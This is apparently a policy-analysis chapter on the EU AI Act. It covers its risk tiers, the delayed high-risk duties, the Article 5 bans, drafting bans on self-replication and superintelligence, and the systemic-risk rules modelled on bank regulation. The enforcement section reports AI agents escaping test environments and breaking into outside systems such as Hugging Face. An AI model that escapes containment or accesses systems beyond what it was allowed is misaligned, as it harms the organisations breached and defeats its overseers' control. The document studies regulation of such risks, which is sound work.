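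The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that providers may find it hard to rebut. The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Even if the court agreed, a system's tier would depend on how its provider describes it, so two assistants with identical abilities could end up in different tiers if one company worded its marketing more carefully.

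Malicious use is even harder to fit into risk tiers. The Commission notes in the same draft that reasonably foreseeable misuse is, by definition, outside a system's intended purpose. A customer service chatbot's classification therefore does not change when someone asks it for help with a weapon, even if it answers competently. Providers of high-risk systems must plan for foreseeable misuse, but only after some other use has put their systems in that tier. Many of the catastrophes that worry AI researchers involve either such misuse or behaviour that nobody intended.

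### Responsibility along the supply chain

Often one company trains a model and another builds a product on it, and a third organisation may use the product. The Act places most high-risk duties on the provider of the finished system. Under Article 25, a deployer can become the provider if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. For example, an HR department that starts ranking applicants with an assistant whose maker has ruled out use in recruitment may take on the provider's duties, including assessing technology that it did not build and cannot inspect.

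The original provider must cooperate and hand over the necessary information unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that keeps the developer out of the high-risk tier can therefore also leave the new provider without documents it needs. The Act's separate rules for models reduce this problem by requiring model developers to inform companies that build on their models about capabilities and limitations, but the rules don't give those companies the ability to retrain a model or remove a dangerous skill from it.

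### Research and testing before sale

Most duties in the Act begin when a provider places a system on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point, except for testing in real-world conditions. This is sensible for a CV screener, which cannot treat an applicant unfairly until someone uses it to assess one. A frontier model could cause harm before its release, for example if thieves copied its weights from the developer's servers or if it attacked outside computers during a badly isolated test.

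Internal use is less clear-cut. "Putting into service" includes supply for the provider's own use, so a system used only within a company's own EU offices can fall under the Act. Its tier would still depend on its purpose, and Annex III has no entry for writing software or conducting AI research. According to the Act's preamble, the duties for models should not apply to a developer's purely internal processes if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could therefore use an unreleased model to speed up its own research without that use falling into any of the four tiers. The tiers also give regulators no ground for stopping a training run, although stopping one is a central example of restraint.

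### The separate chapter on models

The Commission wrote its 2021 proposal before ChatGPT existed and included no special rules for general-purpose models. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, the Council proposed applying some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. In June 2023 the Parliament instead proposed duties for developers of general-purpose models, which it called "foundation models", regardless of how the models would be used.

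In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding duties for models and favoured codes of conduct. Negotiators settled the dispute that December by adding a separate chapter for general-purpose models. All providers of these models have basic duties on documentation, copyright and training data, with some relief for open-source models. Developers of the most capable models have additional duties, including evaluation and the mitigation of systemic risk. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

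The legislators created a second scheme for general-purpose models, in effect conceding that the AI Act's four risk tiers could not adequately cover them. Critics of risk language who judge the Act's treatment of catastrophe by the tiers alone therefore overlook the most relevant provisions. "High-risk" in EU law mostly refers to uses such as exam scoring and loan decisions. The provisions that come closest to addressing catastrophe are in the chapter on general-purpose models, which does not use the tiers.

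### Critics and defenders of the list

Critics of the tiers disagree about what is wrong with them. The German legal scholar Martin Ebers, in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), supports regulating AI by risk but argues that important provisions of the Act fail to do so. He thinks careful implementation could fix much of this. Margot Kaminski, an American law professor, goes further in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023). She argues that treating harms as risks is a choice with consequences, because risk regulation copes badly with harms that nobody can quantify and gives the public few ways to take part. Better measurement would address Ebers's objection, but it would do little about Kaminski's and might worsen the problems she describes.

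Fry's view is closer to Kaminski's. She argues that any ranking of risks involves a judgement about whose interests matter most, and that such judgements tend to reproduce existing inequalities and leave out marginalised groups. The Act partly supports this argument, since a group with no influence when legislators write the list will struggle to add its concerns later. But the same argument applies to nearly all legislation, and a written list at least lets outsiders see what the legislators left out.

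Another objection concerns harms that build up across millions of individually harmless uses. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, argues that regulators who concentrate on measurable risks overlook how chatbots affect public debate, for example by giving each user a private echo chamber. He considers risk regulation well suited to preventing crises in national security and public health, so his criticism does not extend to its use against catastrophes. He also worries that apocalyptic talk about AI distracts from its resemblance to social media.

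One argument for use-based tiers is that they limit compliance costs. As Fry describes it, supporters want to reduce the most serious harms while leaving harmless systems unregulated. The maker of a spam filter shouldn't need a lawyer just because its supplier's model could also screen CVs. A company can also check a list of regulated uses before building anything, and it cannot get into a lower tier by arguing that harm is unlikely, except through the narrow exemptions.

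Use is also a good predictor of rights violations. Whether software discriminates in hiring depends on who uses it, on whom, and for what decision, and legislators knew a good deal about those settings before AI arrived. The case for tiers by use is much weaker for dangers that come from a model's abilities. Any product that uses the model's weights can have the same dangerous abilities, and legislators cannot list in advance the purposes of people who intend to conceal them. The case is therefore strong for the harms the EU originally had in mind, but it gives little reason to extend tiers by use to frontier models.

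### The delay of the high-risk duties

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before the first deadline and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In the preamble, the legislators blame late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up authorities and assessment procedures, which they say made compliance more burdensome than expected.

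A company that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission requested them from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard had been published by October 2026. The Commission's guidelines on classification were also late. They were due by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not present a draft until 19 May, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* found no formal timetable for adopting it.

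The Omnibus also narrowed the product safety route. Under the new definition, AI that only improves convenience or performance does not perform a safety function, though it still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. The legislators used the language of risk to argue for covering fewer systems, explaining that the old wording could extend the high-risk tier further than "the risk-based approach" justified.

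Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready, and advises companies not to expect another extension. That is prudent, but legislators could still move the dates again. The same law left the existing bans and the duties for models in force, and added a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. That ban applies from December 2026, a year before the first high-risk duties, although legislators agreed on those duties two years before they agreed on the ban.

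The high-risk tier thus proved easy to postpone because so much of it depends on standards, assessors and authorities that the Act did not supply. The delay is evidence that the tier constrains companies only weakly, but not that risk language is the cause, since any detailed product law needs similar support. The legislators insist that they have not reduced the level of protection. That may be true of the duties once they apply, but an applicant rejected by CV-screening software in early 2027 will have to rely on older laws against discrimination and misuse of personal data. A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the deadline may also generally keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

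## The prohibited tier as the place for outright bans

Article 5 of the AI Act bans ten AI practices, eight of them since February 2025 and two since 2 December 2026. None of the other instruments compared earlier has enforceable bans, so anyone who wants to ban a dangerous system would look to Article 5 first. But legislators wrote it to address harms to the rights and dignity of particular people, so a ban aimed at preventing catastrophe is hard to express in its terms.

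### What a regulator has to prove

The table condenses the overview in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) and adds the two new bans.

| Practice | What makes it unlawful | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation or deception | It distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm | None |
| Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | The same distortion and harm | None |
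| Social scoring | The score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to the behaviour | None |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | The prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment based on verifiable facts |
| Scraping facial images | Untargeted collection from the internet or CCTV for facial recognition databases | None |
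| Emotion recognition | It takes place at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric categorisation | It infers traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired datasets |
| Live biometric identification | Police use it at a distance in publicly accessible spaces | Searches for certain victims and suspects, and prevention of certain threats |
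| Intimate imagery (from December 2026) | It realistically depicts an identifiable person without explicit consent | Edits that do not increase exposure |
| Child sexual abuse material (from December 2026) | The system generates or manipulates it | Defences in national law, such as for criminal investigations |

Most of these bans are narrower than their names suggest. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the full wording of the ban on manipulation. Under that wording, if a companionship app talked a lonely customer into emptying her savings account, the regulator would have to show that the app used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, that these appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed decision, that she would otherwise have decided differently, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely. It would not have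 to show that the company intended to distort her behaviour, since the effect is enough. Consumer law might apply if the app had manipulated her into a trivial purchase, but Article 5 would not, because the harm would not be significant.

Breaching one of the new bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), and people can enforce the bans directly in court. Under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU's AI Office supervises most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that ignores its orders.

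Enforcement has lagged behind the bans. The original eight bans began to apply 18 months before the rules on enforcing them. In December 2026, Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had not appointed the authorities the Act requires, according to a Politico report summarised in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*.

### The exception for the police

The European Parliament wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, while member states wanted to keep it available to the police. The compromise resembles a licensing system. Police may scan a crowd to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes.

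Before police can scan faces live, a member state must pass a law allowing it. The police force must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and obtain authorisation from a court or independent authority. In an urgent case it can start scanning and request authorisation within 24 hours. Identifying the same faces later from recorded footage is classed as high-risk and is not banned. One would expect the conditions on live scanning to appear in the high-risk tier, and they show that placing an activity in the prohibited tier does not guarantee that it stops.

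### How the list grew

Unlike the high-risk list, the bans in Article 5 can change only through new legislation. The Commission reviews both every year, as set out on its *Article 112* page. Under the first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), a new ban requires both an AI practice that undermines EU values or fundamental rights and a gap in other EU law.

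Commission officials consulted the member states, collected 547 responses from the public and examined 3,791 incidents that an OECD monitor had recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. Most states at the relevant meeting saw no need for more bans. One proposed a ban on AI intended for malware that could harm critical infrastructure, but the Commission thought existing laws probably covered the risk. Just over 10% of the public respondents suggested additions.

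In their closer analysis, the officials considered only damage that had occurred or had been reasonably likely to occur. This is a sensible way to find abuses that legislators overlooked, but it is badly suited to catastrophes that have never happened. The Act does not require this limit, so a later review could drop it.

The review found a gap concerning intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, but it did not lead to the new bans. Negotiators had already agreed on those on 7 May 2026, 13 days before the Commission sent its report.

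A scandal over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, prompted the ban. Grok had briefly let users create sexualised images of real people, including Sweden's deputy prime minister. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. According to UA.News, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, initiated the ban. Ireland supported the idea in comments to the Council of the EU (2026) but asked for careful drafting. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament passed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) records the Parliament's final vote in June as 423 to 57.

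The new bans apply to a provider that intends its system to produce the forbidden material. They also apply if people can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain the material without significant technical modification and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. An image generator sold for designing advertisements can therefore be illegal because of what users can do with it. This goes beyond the Act's other tiers, where foreseeable misuse does not affect a system's classification.

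Sergey Lagodinsky, another Green member who worked on the ban, wanted to "tackle the technology behind it and ban it" (Entrevue, *Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority says the rules concern the purpose and use of systems, not the technology itself (Attack of the Fanboy, *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December*, 2026). The text mostly supports her. According to its preamble, the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of abuse, so the law allows some residual risk even in its prohibited tier.

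Nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the bans took effect, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. The first day is too early to judge the bans, but the finding shows that they need enforcement.

### Uses and effects, not capabilities

All ten bans concern selling a system, putting it into service or using it. None forbids training a system, possessing one, or exceeding a certain model size or amount of computing power. The Act's exclusion for research applies to these bans too. The Act also excludes military systems and, as Mobile World Live's *EU forges ahead with controversial AI laws* notes, national security. Article 5 therefore does not cover an autonomous weapon developed solely for an army, however dangerous it is.

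In autumn 2025, two public appeals called for a different kind of ban. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement. More than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates, former heads of state, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and some employees of leading AI companies. The call did not list specific limits, but its organisers suggested examples, including bans on AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that can replicate themselves without human authorisation.

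The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published its Statement on Superintelligence the following month. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former US national security adviser Susan Rice and right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 other people later signed.

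None of the six instruments has adopted either demand. The EU extended its list of bans in Article 5 after both appeals, but only to sexual imagery. The 2026 campaign to slow AI development has not led to any additions to the list.

### Drafting a ban on self-replication

To add self-replicating systems to Article 5, legislators could follow the newest bans and forbid companies to sell a system if copying itself to other computers without permission is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate. That wording would work fairly well for a finished product, because testers could run the system in isolation and record how often it copied itself, and a regulator could act on the results before any harm occurred.

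The main weakness is that the ban on sale may apply too late, because a system able to copy itself might leave the developer's computers during training or testing. Adding a ban on use would not solve this, because the newest bans cover only people who use a system for the forbidden purpose, and a system might replicate without anyone having asked it to. The usual remedy, ordering the company to withdraw the product, would not remove copies running on machines the company does not control.

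Legislators could try to ban the ability to self-replicate instead of the behaviour, but they would have to separate it from ordinary skills, since useful software agents already copy files, rent servers and install programs. The AI Act's preamble lists self-replication among the possible risks of general-purpose models, and the Hiroshima code asks developers to pay attention to it in testing. In both cases the drafters chose to have companies manage the risk.

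### Drafting a ban on superintelligence

A ban on *developing* superintelligence would require more rewriting. Legislators would have to extend Article 5 to cover development as well as sale and use, and amend the Act's exclusion for research.

They would also need a usable definition. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, but nobody can test for that until the system exists. A workable ban would have to rely on something measurable in advance, such as the computing power used in training. It would catch some harmless large models and might miss a dangerous one trained efficiently. Before the ban could be lifted, someone would also have to decide whether scientists had reached a consensus and the public had agreed, whereas Article 5's bans last until legislators repeal them.

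A ban on *selling* superintelligence in the EU would easily fit the existing wording. But it would take effect only after the event that the signatories want to prevent, and it would not stop a company outside the EU from training the system.

These difficulties come from using a product law to impose an outright ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states to develop chemical weapons, whether or not anyone sells them, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings. A ban on training would probably need a separate law or treaty, with inspections of data centres.

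### The nearest equivalents elsewhere

The Council of Europe's convention mentions bans in more general terms. Article 16 obliges each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Like Article 5, the clause concerns uses. The only firm duty is to make the assessment, so a government that considers a ban and decides against it has complied.

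Under the G7's Hiroshima principles, organisations should not "develop or deploy" advanced AI in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, among other harms. The principles call such conduct "not acceptable". This covers development, which Article 5 of the EU AI Act leaves out, and is broad enough to include catastrophic risks. But the principles do not define a substantial risk, so each developer judges its own conduct. Some companies have since set their own conditions for stopping development or deployment, which are more specific but still voluntary.

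### Does a short list of bans legitimise the rest?

One criticism of the prohibited tier is that it makes everything below it look acceptable. The Commission's review contains some evidence for this. Several respondents wanted a ban on emotion recognition in settings such as migration, where it currently counts as high-risk. The Commission saw no immediate need, citing a lack of empirical evidence that the high-risk rules were insufficient. The high-risk tier thus gave the Commission a reason to refuse a ban, even though such evidence could hardly have existed because the tier's rules had not begun to apply.

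The Act also creates a legal obstacle to national bans. According to its preamble, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them to, so a national ban on something the Act merely regulates would invite a court challenge. A government that wanted to stop a training run could argue that research falls outside the Act, or that the matter concerns national security, but it would be taking a legal risk.

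However, the AI Act has both fixed tiers and enforceable bans, so tiers do not seem to prevent bans. The list of bans grew within two years of the Act's entry into force, through a law intended to lighten the burden on companies. Placing a system in a lower tier also does not permit it permanently, since Article 82 lets national authorities act against a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still endangers people.

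The additions of 2026 therefore show that risk-based law can produce and extend real bans, but they provide much less evidence about catastrophic risk. Both concern abuse with identifiable victims, much of which was already criminal, and legislators acted after a public scandal. A ban on self-replication or superintelligence would have to pass without a comparable record of harm, and the Commission would be unlikely to recommend one under its current method of review.

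## Systemic risk: a financial concept applied to general-purpose models

The EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models depend on the term "systemic risk", which bank regulators made familiar after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. EU legislators adopted the term and some of the tools that accompany it in financial regulation, but not those that restrict banks most.

### What systemic risk means in finance

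In April 2009, G20 leaders asked for guidance on identifying financial institutions and markets whose failure would cause widespread damage. Staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) responded that October with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy. Both the impairment and the potential harm are necessary, so a stock market crash that makes millions of people poorer is not systemic in this sense if banks keep lending and payments still go through.

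The definition builds on externalities, the costs that one party's decisions impose on others. A bank weighs its own profits against its possible losses but has little reason to consider what its collapse would cost everyone else.

Because banks and funds lend to one another (interconnection), one failure can cause others (contagion). When the US investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, a money market fund that held its debt could not repay savers in full, and investors rushed to withdraw money from similar funds. Banks that have never dealt with each other can also fail together if they own the same assets (common exposure). When one bank has to sell mortgage bonds quickly, their price falls for every bank that holds them.

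The IMF, BIS and FSB staff proposed three criteria for judging an institution's importance: its size, how easily others could replace its services, and its links to other institutions. They advised against a sharp line between systemic and non-systemic institutions, since a minor bank can become important in a panic. They also warned that firms would be encouraged to game very specific criteria.

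### The regulators' tools

Since 2011, the Financial Stability Board has published an annual list of the banks whose failure would threaten the global financial system. *The systemic importance of financial institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) explains why regulators need to single out institutions. Safeguards have to be strong enough for the whole system, but regulators can only impose them on individual firms, so they need a way to divide the total risk among those firms.

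Banks on the list must fund more of their business with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. This capital surcharge ranges from 1% to 3.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets and rises with the bank's systemic importance. Before regulators introduced it, the IMF (2010) pointed out that links between banks are hard to measure and that a surcharge based on systemic risk could rise during a downturn, just when banks are short of money.

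In a stress test, supervisors calculate whether each bank would survive a severe recession. In 2009, US authorities tested 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total.

Large banks must prepare plans that explain how the authorities could close or sell them without stopping payments or using public money. Regulators call these plans "living wills" and the process "resolution".

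### From banks to online platforms

Since 2010, EU financial law has defined systemic risk as a disruption with the potential for "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy" (quoted in Carey, *Regulating Uncertainty*, 2025). The AI Act similarly refers to a "significant impact on the Union market". The resemblance suggests that the drafters had the financial concept in mind, but they could also have drawn on a wider usage. Carey notes that a 2003 OECD report had already applied the term to threats to health, transport and telecommunications.

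The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 came in between. It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks" every year. These fall into four groups: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to children, health and well-being. As Carey points out, the law does not define "systemic risk".

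This law uses only one of the three financial criteria, size, to decide which companies it covers. A false rumour spread on one video platform may do enormous damage by influencing an election, but it does not cause other platforms to fail. The EU had therefore begun to use "systemic" for large-scale harm before it applied the word to AI models.

### The definition in the AI Act

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk by three features. The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

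High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. This relative standard is a poor measure of danger, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen more contagious does not become safer when a competitor releases a more capable model.

The rules for classifying a particular model are on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. For a language model, a common approximation is:

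training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the total is 0.96 × 10^25, just below it, although the two models would probably have almost the same abilities. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about twice the threshold.

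According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and officials should supplement it with capability tests. The Commission can make both changes without a full legislative procedure.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the training data, the model's autonomy and its reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A developer whose model meets the compute threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains.

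### The duties in Article 55

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page lists four additional duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those from the model's development. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

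None of these duties sets a maximum level of risk. A developer that expects to pass 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it does not need permission to continue training.

### What the EU copied and what it left out

| Feature | Systemically important banks | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | Annual list, based on several indicators | Compute threshold or Commission decision |
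| Gradation | Surcharge rises with importance | One class with the same duties |
| Risk assessment | By the bank and its supervisor | By the developer, with Commission review |
| Incident reports | Required in the EU for major IT failures | Required for serious incidents |
| Buffer | Extra capital | None in the Act |
| Limit on size | US ban on mergers that create a firm with over 10% of the sector's liabilities | None |
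| Tests run by the supervisor | Regular and compulsory | Possible, but not routine |
| Orderly failure | Plan required in advance | Power to withdraw or recall a model, with no plan required |

The AI Act has equivalents of designation, risk assessment and incident reporting, although incident reporting owes at least as much to aviation and cybersecurity as to banking. It has no equivalent of gradation. Carey objects that sorting models into only two classes abandons the proportionality on which risk-based regulation depends. The two-class scheme also departs from the 2009 guidance, which advised regulators to score institutions along a range.

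It makes sense that the Act does not require capital buffers, because capital can cover financial losses but cannot reverse a pandemic. The closest substitute would be a safety margin between what a model can do and what would be dangerous. The Act does not require one, although the EU's voluntary code for developers includes a margin in its rule on whether to proceed with a model. Safety margins are the mark of riskification, so leaving them to a voluntary code weakens the claim that the Act itself treats these models with precaution.

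For AI models, a limit on size would mean a cap on training compute. The EU uses compute only to decide which providers have extra duties. Limits on size are uncommon in finance too, so their absence is less striking than the lack of any plan for orderly failure.

If hospitals, banks and thousands of smaller firms built products on one model and the Commission then found the model dangerous, a recall would disable their products too. Officials who expect this may hesitate to order the recall, just as governments hesitated to let large banks fail in 2008. Living wills are supposed to make the threat of closing a bank credible. A comparable plan for a model could identify substitutes and give customers time to switch, but the Act does not require one. Even a good plan would not help if the weights were already public or stolen, because the developer could not take them back.

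### Contagion or large harm?

In the AI Act, "systemic" mostly means large-scale. If a model helps one group build a biological weapon, the harm could be catastrophic even though no AI system brought down another. Carey describes the concept as shifting from failures within a network of institutions to harms that arise from a technology's interaction with society. He adds that systemic financial risk is well documented, whereas the risks of general-purpose models remain speculative and diffuse.

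The definition's phrase about spreading along the value chain preserves part of the older, financial meaning. Products built on the same model share its flaws, much as banks holding the same mortgage bonds share the losses. But the Act counts this common exposure only when it is specific to high-impact capabilities. A cheap, mediocre model that most European banks use to check payments for fraud could cause a systemic event in the financial sense by failing on a busy day. Its developer would have no duties under Article 55 unless the Commission designated the model for its reach, and the developer could cite the definition's reference to capabilities to argue against designation.

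Carey concludes that systemic risk in the Act is a stand-in for uncertainty about what models might do and leaves developers to decide much of what the term covers. He wants models regulated but thinks this concept is a poor basis for regulation. His criticism of the definition is convincing, but it applies less well to the rules as a whole because the voluntary code for developers names specific dangers.

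### The Code of Practice

Developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. Independent experts drafted the code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote its safety and security chapter (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The chapter is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Most of the companies concerned have signed. Meta refused in July 2025 but is still subject to Article 55.

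The chapter specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must address:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. None of the four specified risks requires contagion, which confirms that "systemic" refers to the size of the harm.

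Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it manages systemic risk in general. Before releasing a model, it also gives the AI Office a report on that model's risks and safeguards. The chapter's ten commitments cover the framework, the identification, analysis and acceptance of risks, safety and security measures, model reports, the allocation of responsibility, incident reports and record-keeping.

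Commitment 8 concerns who in the company is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report of 28 October, analyses its three measures. Companies must allocate four responsibilities, give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The responsibilities are:

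- *Risk oversight*, for example by a committee of the board.
- *Risk ownership*, by the managers whose work creates the risk.
- *Support and monitoring*, by specialists such as a chief risk officer, who advise those managers and check their decisions.
- *Risk assurance*, by auditors who examine whether the arrangement works.

Banks have long separated risk-taking, risk control and internal audit in a similar way, calling them the "three lines of defence". The AI rules therefore resemble a bank's internal organisation more than the external limits on banks. This structure can prevent a warning from getting lost between departments, but it cannot force a board to act on it. The report uses ordinary methods of legal interpretation and practices from safety-critical industries to produce a checklist for allocating the four roles. It concentrates on these roles because they still most needed clarification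 when the code was 15 months old.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, require safeguards, restrict or recall a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. That is less than the 7% maximum for breaching one of the Act's bans, so a company faces a lower maximum fine for mishandling a catastrophic risk than for selling employers a prohibited emotion-recognition tool.

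In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where those discussions are not enough. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the AI Office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

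The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and its recipients included some of the most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

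These requests followed several incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

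It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules do not apply during testing but argues that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some legal experts disagree.

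The Commission's reading has some support in the text. Article 55 mentions risks from development, and developers must notify the Commission once they know a model will cross the threshold, which can be before release. But if the official is right, the duties begin only after the escape they are meant to prevent. Bank supervisors do not have this problem, because their authority comes from the bank's licence and does not depend on a product launch.

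By mid-October, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. She said requests for information were the first step and formal investigations could follow.

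Virkkunen also called testing by outside experts an obligation under the AI Act. Article 55 does not mention outside experts, and the detailed requirement comes from the code. A developer that has not signed the code could dispute her claim.

The EU may still add tests run by the supervisor, one of the main tools missing from its copy of the financial approach. A regulation in force since 10 August sets out how the Commission obtains access to a model and appoints independent experts (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page). The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Three civil society groups demanded this kind of capacity in an open letter to EU leaders because the strictest duties rely on developers' own declarations, for example about how much compute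 they used (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### The case for the borrowing

The financial concept gave legislators a way to regulate a model regardless of its use, which the Act's tiers cannot do. Under the systemic risk rules, a developer must consider biological weapons even if it advertises its model only for writing emails. The relief for open-source models does not apply to models with systemic risk. The exemption for purely internal uses apparently does not apply either, because according to the preamble these models should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". A preamble is not binding on its own, but courts use it to interpret the law.

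The reasoning about externalities also applies well to AI, even though the reasoning about contagion mostly does not. An AI company that releases a dangerous model can lose at most its own value, while other people could lose far more. Like a large bank, the company therefore has too little reason to be careful. This is an argument for public supervision whether or not the harm spreads from one system to another.

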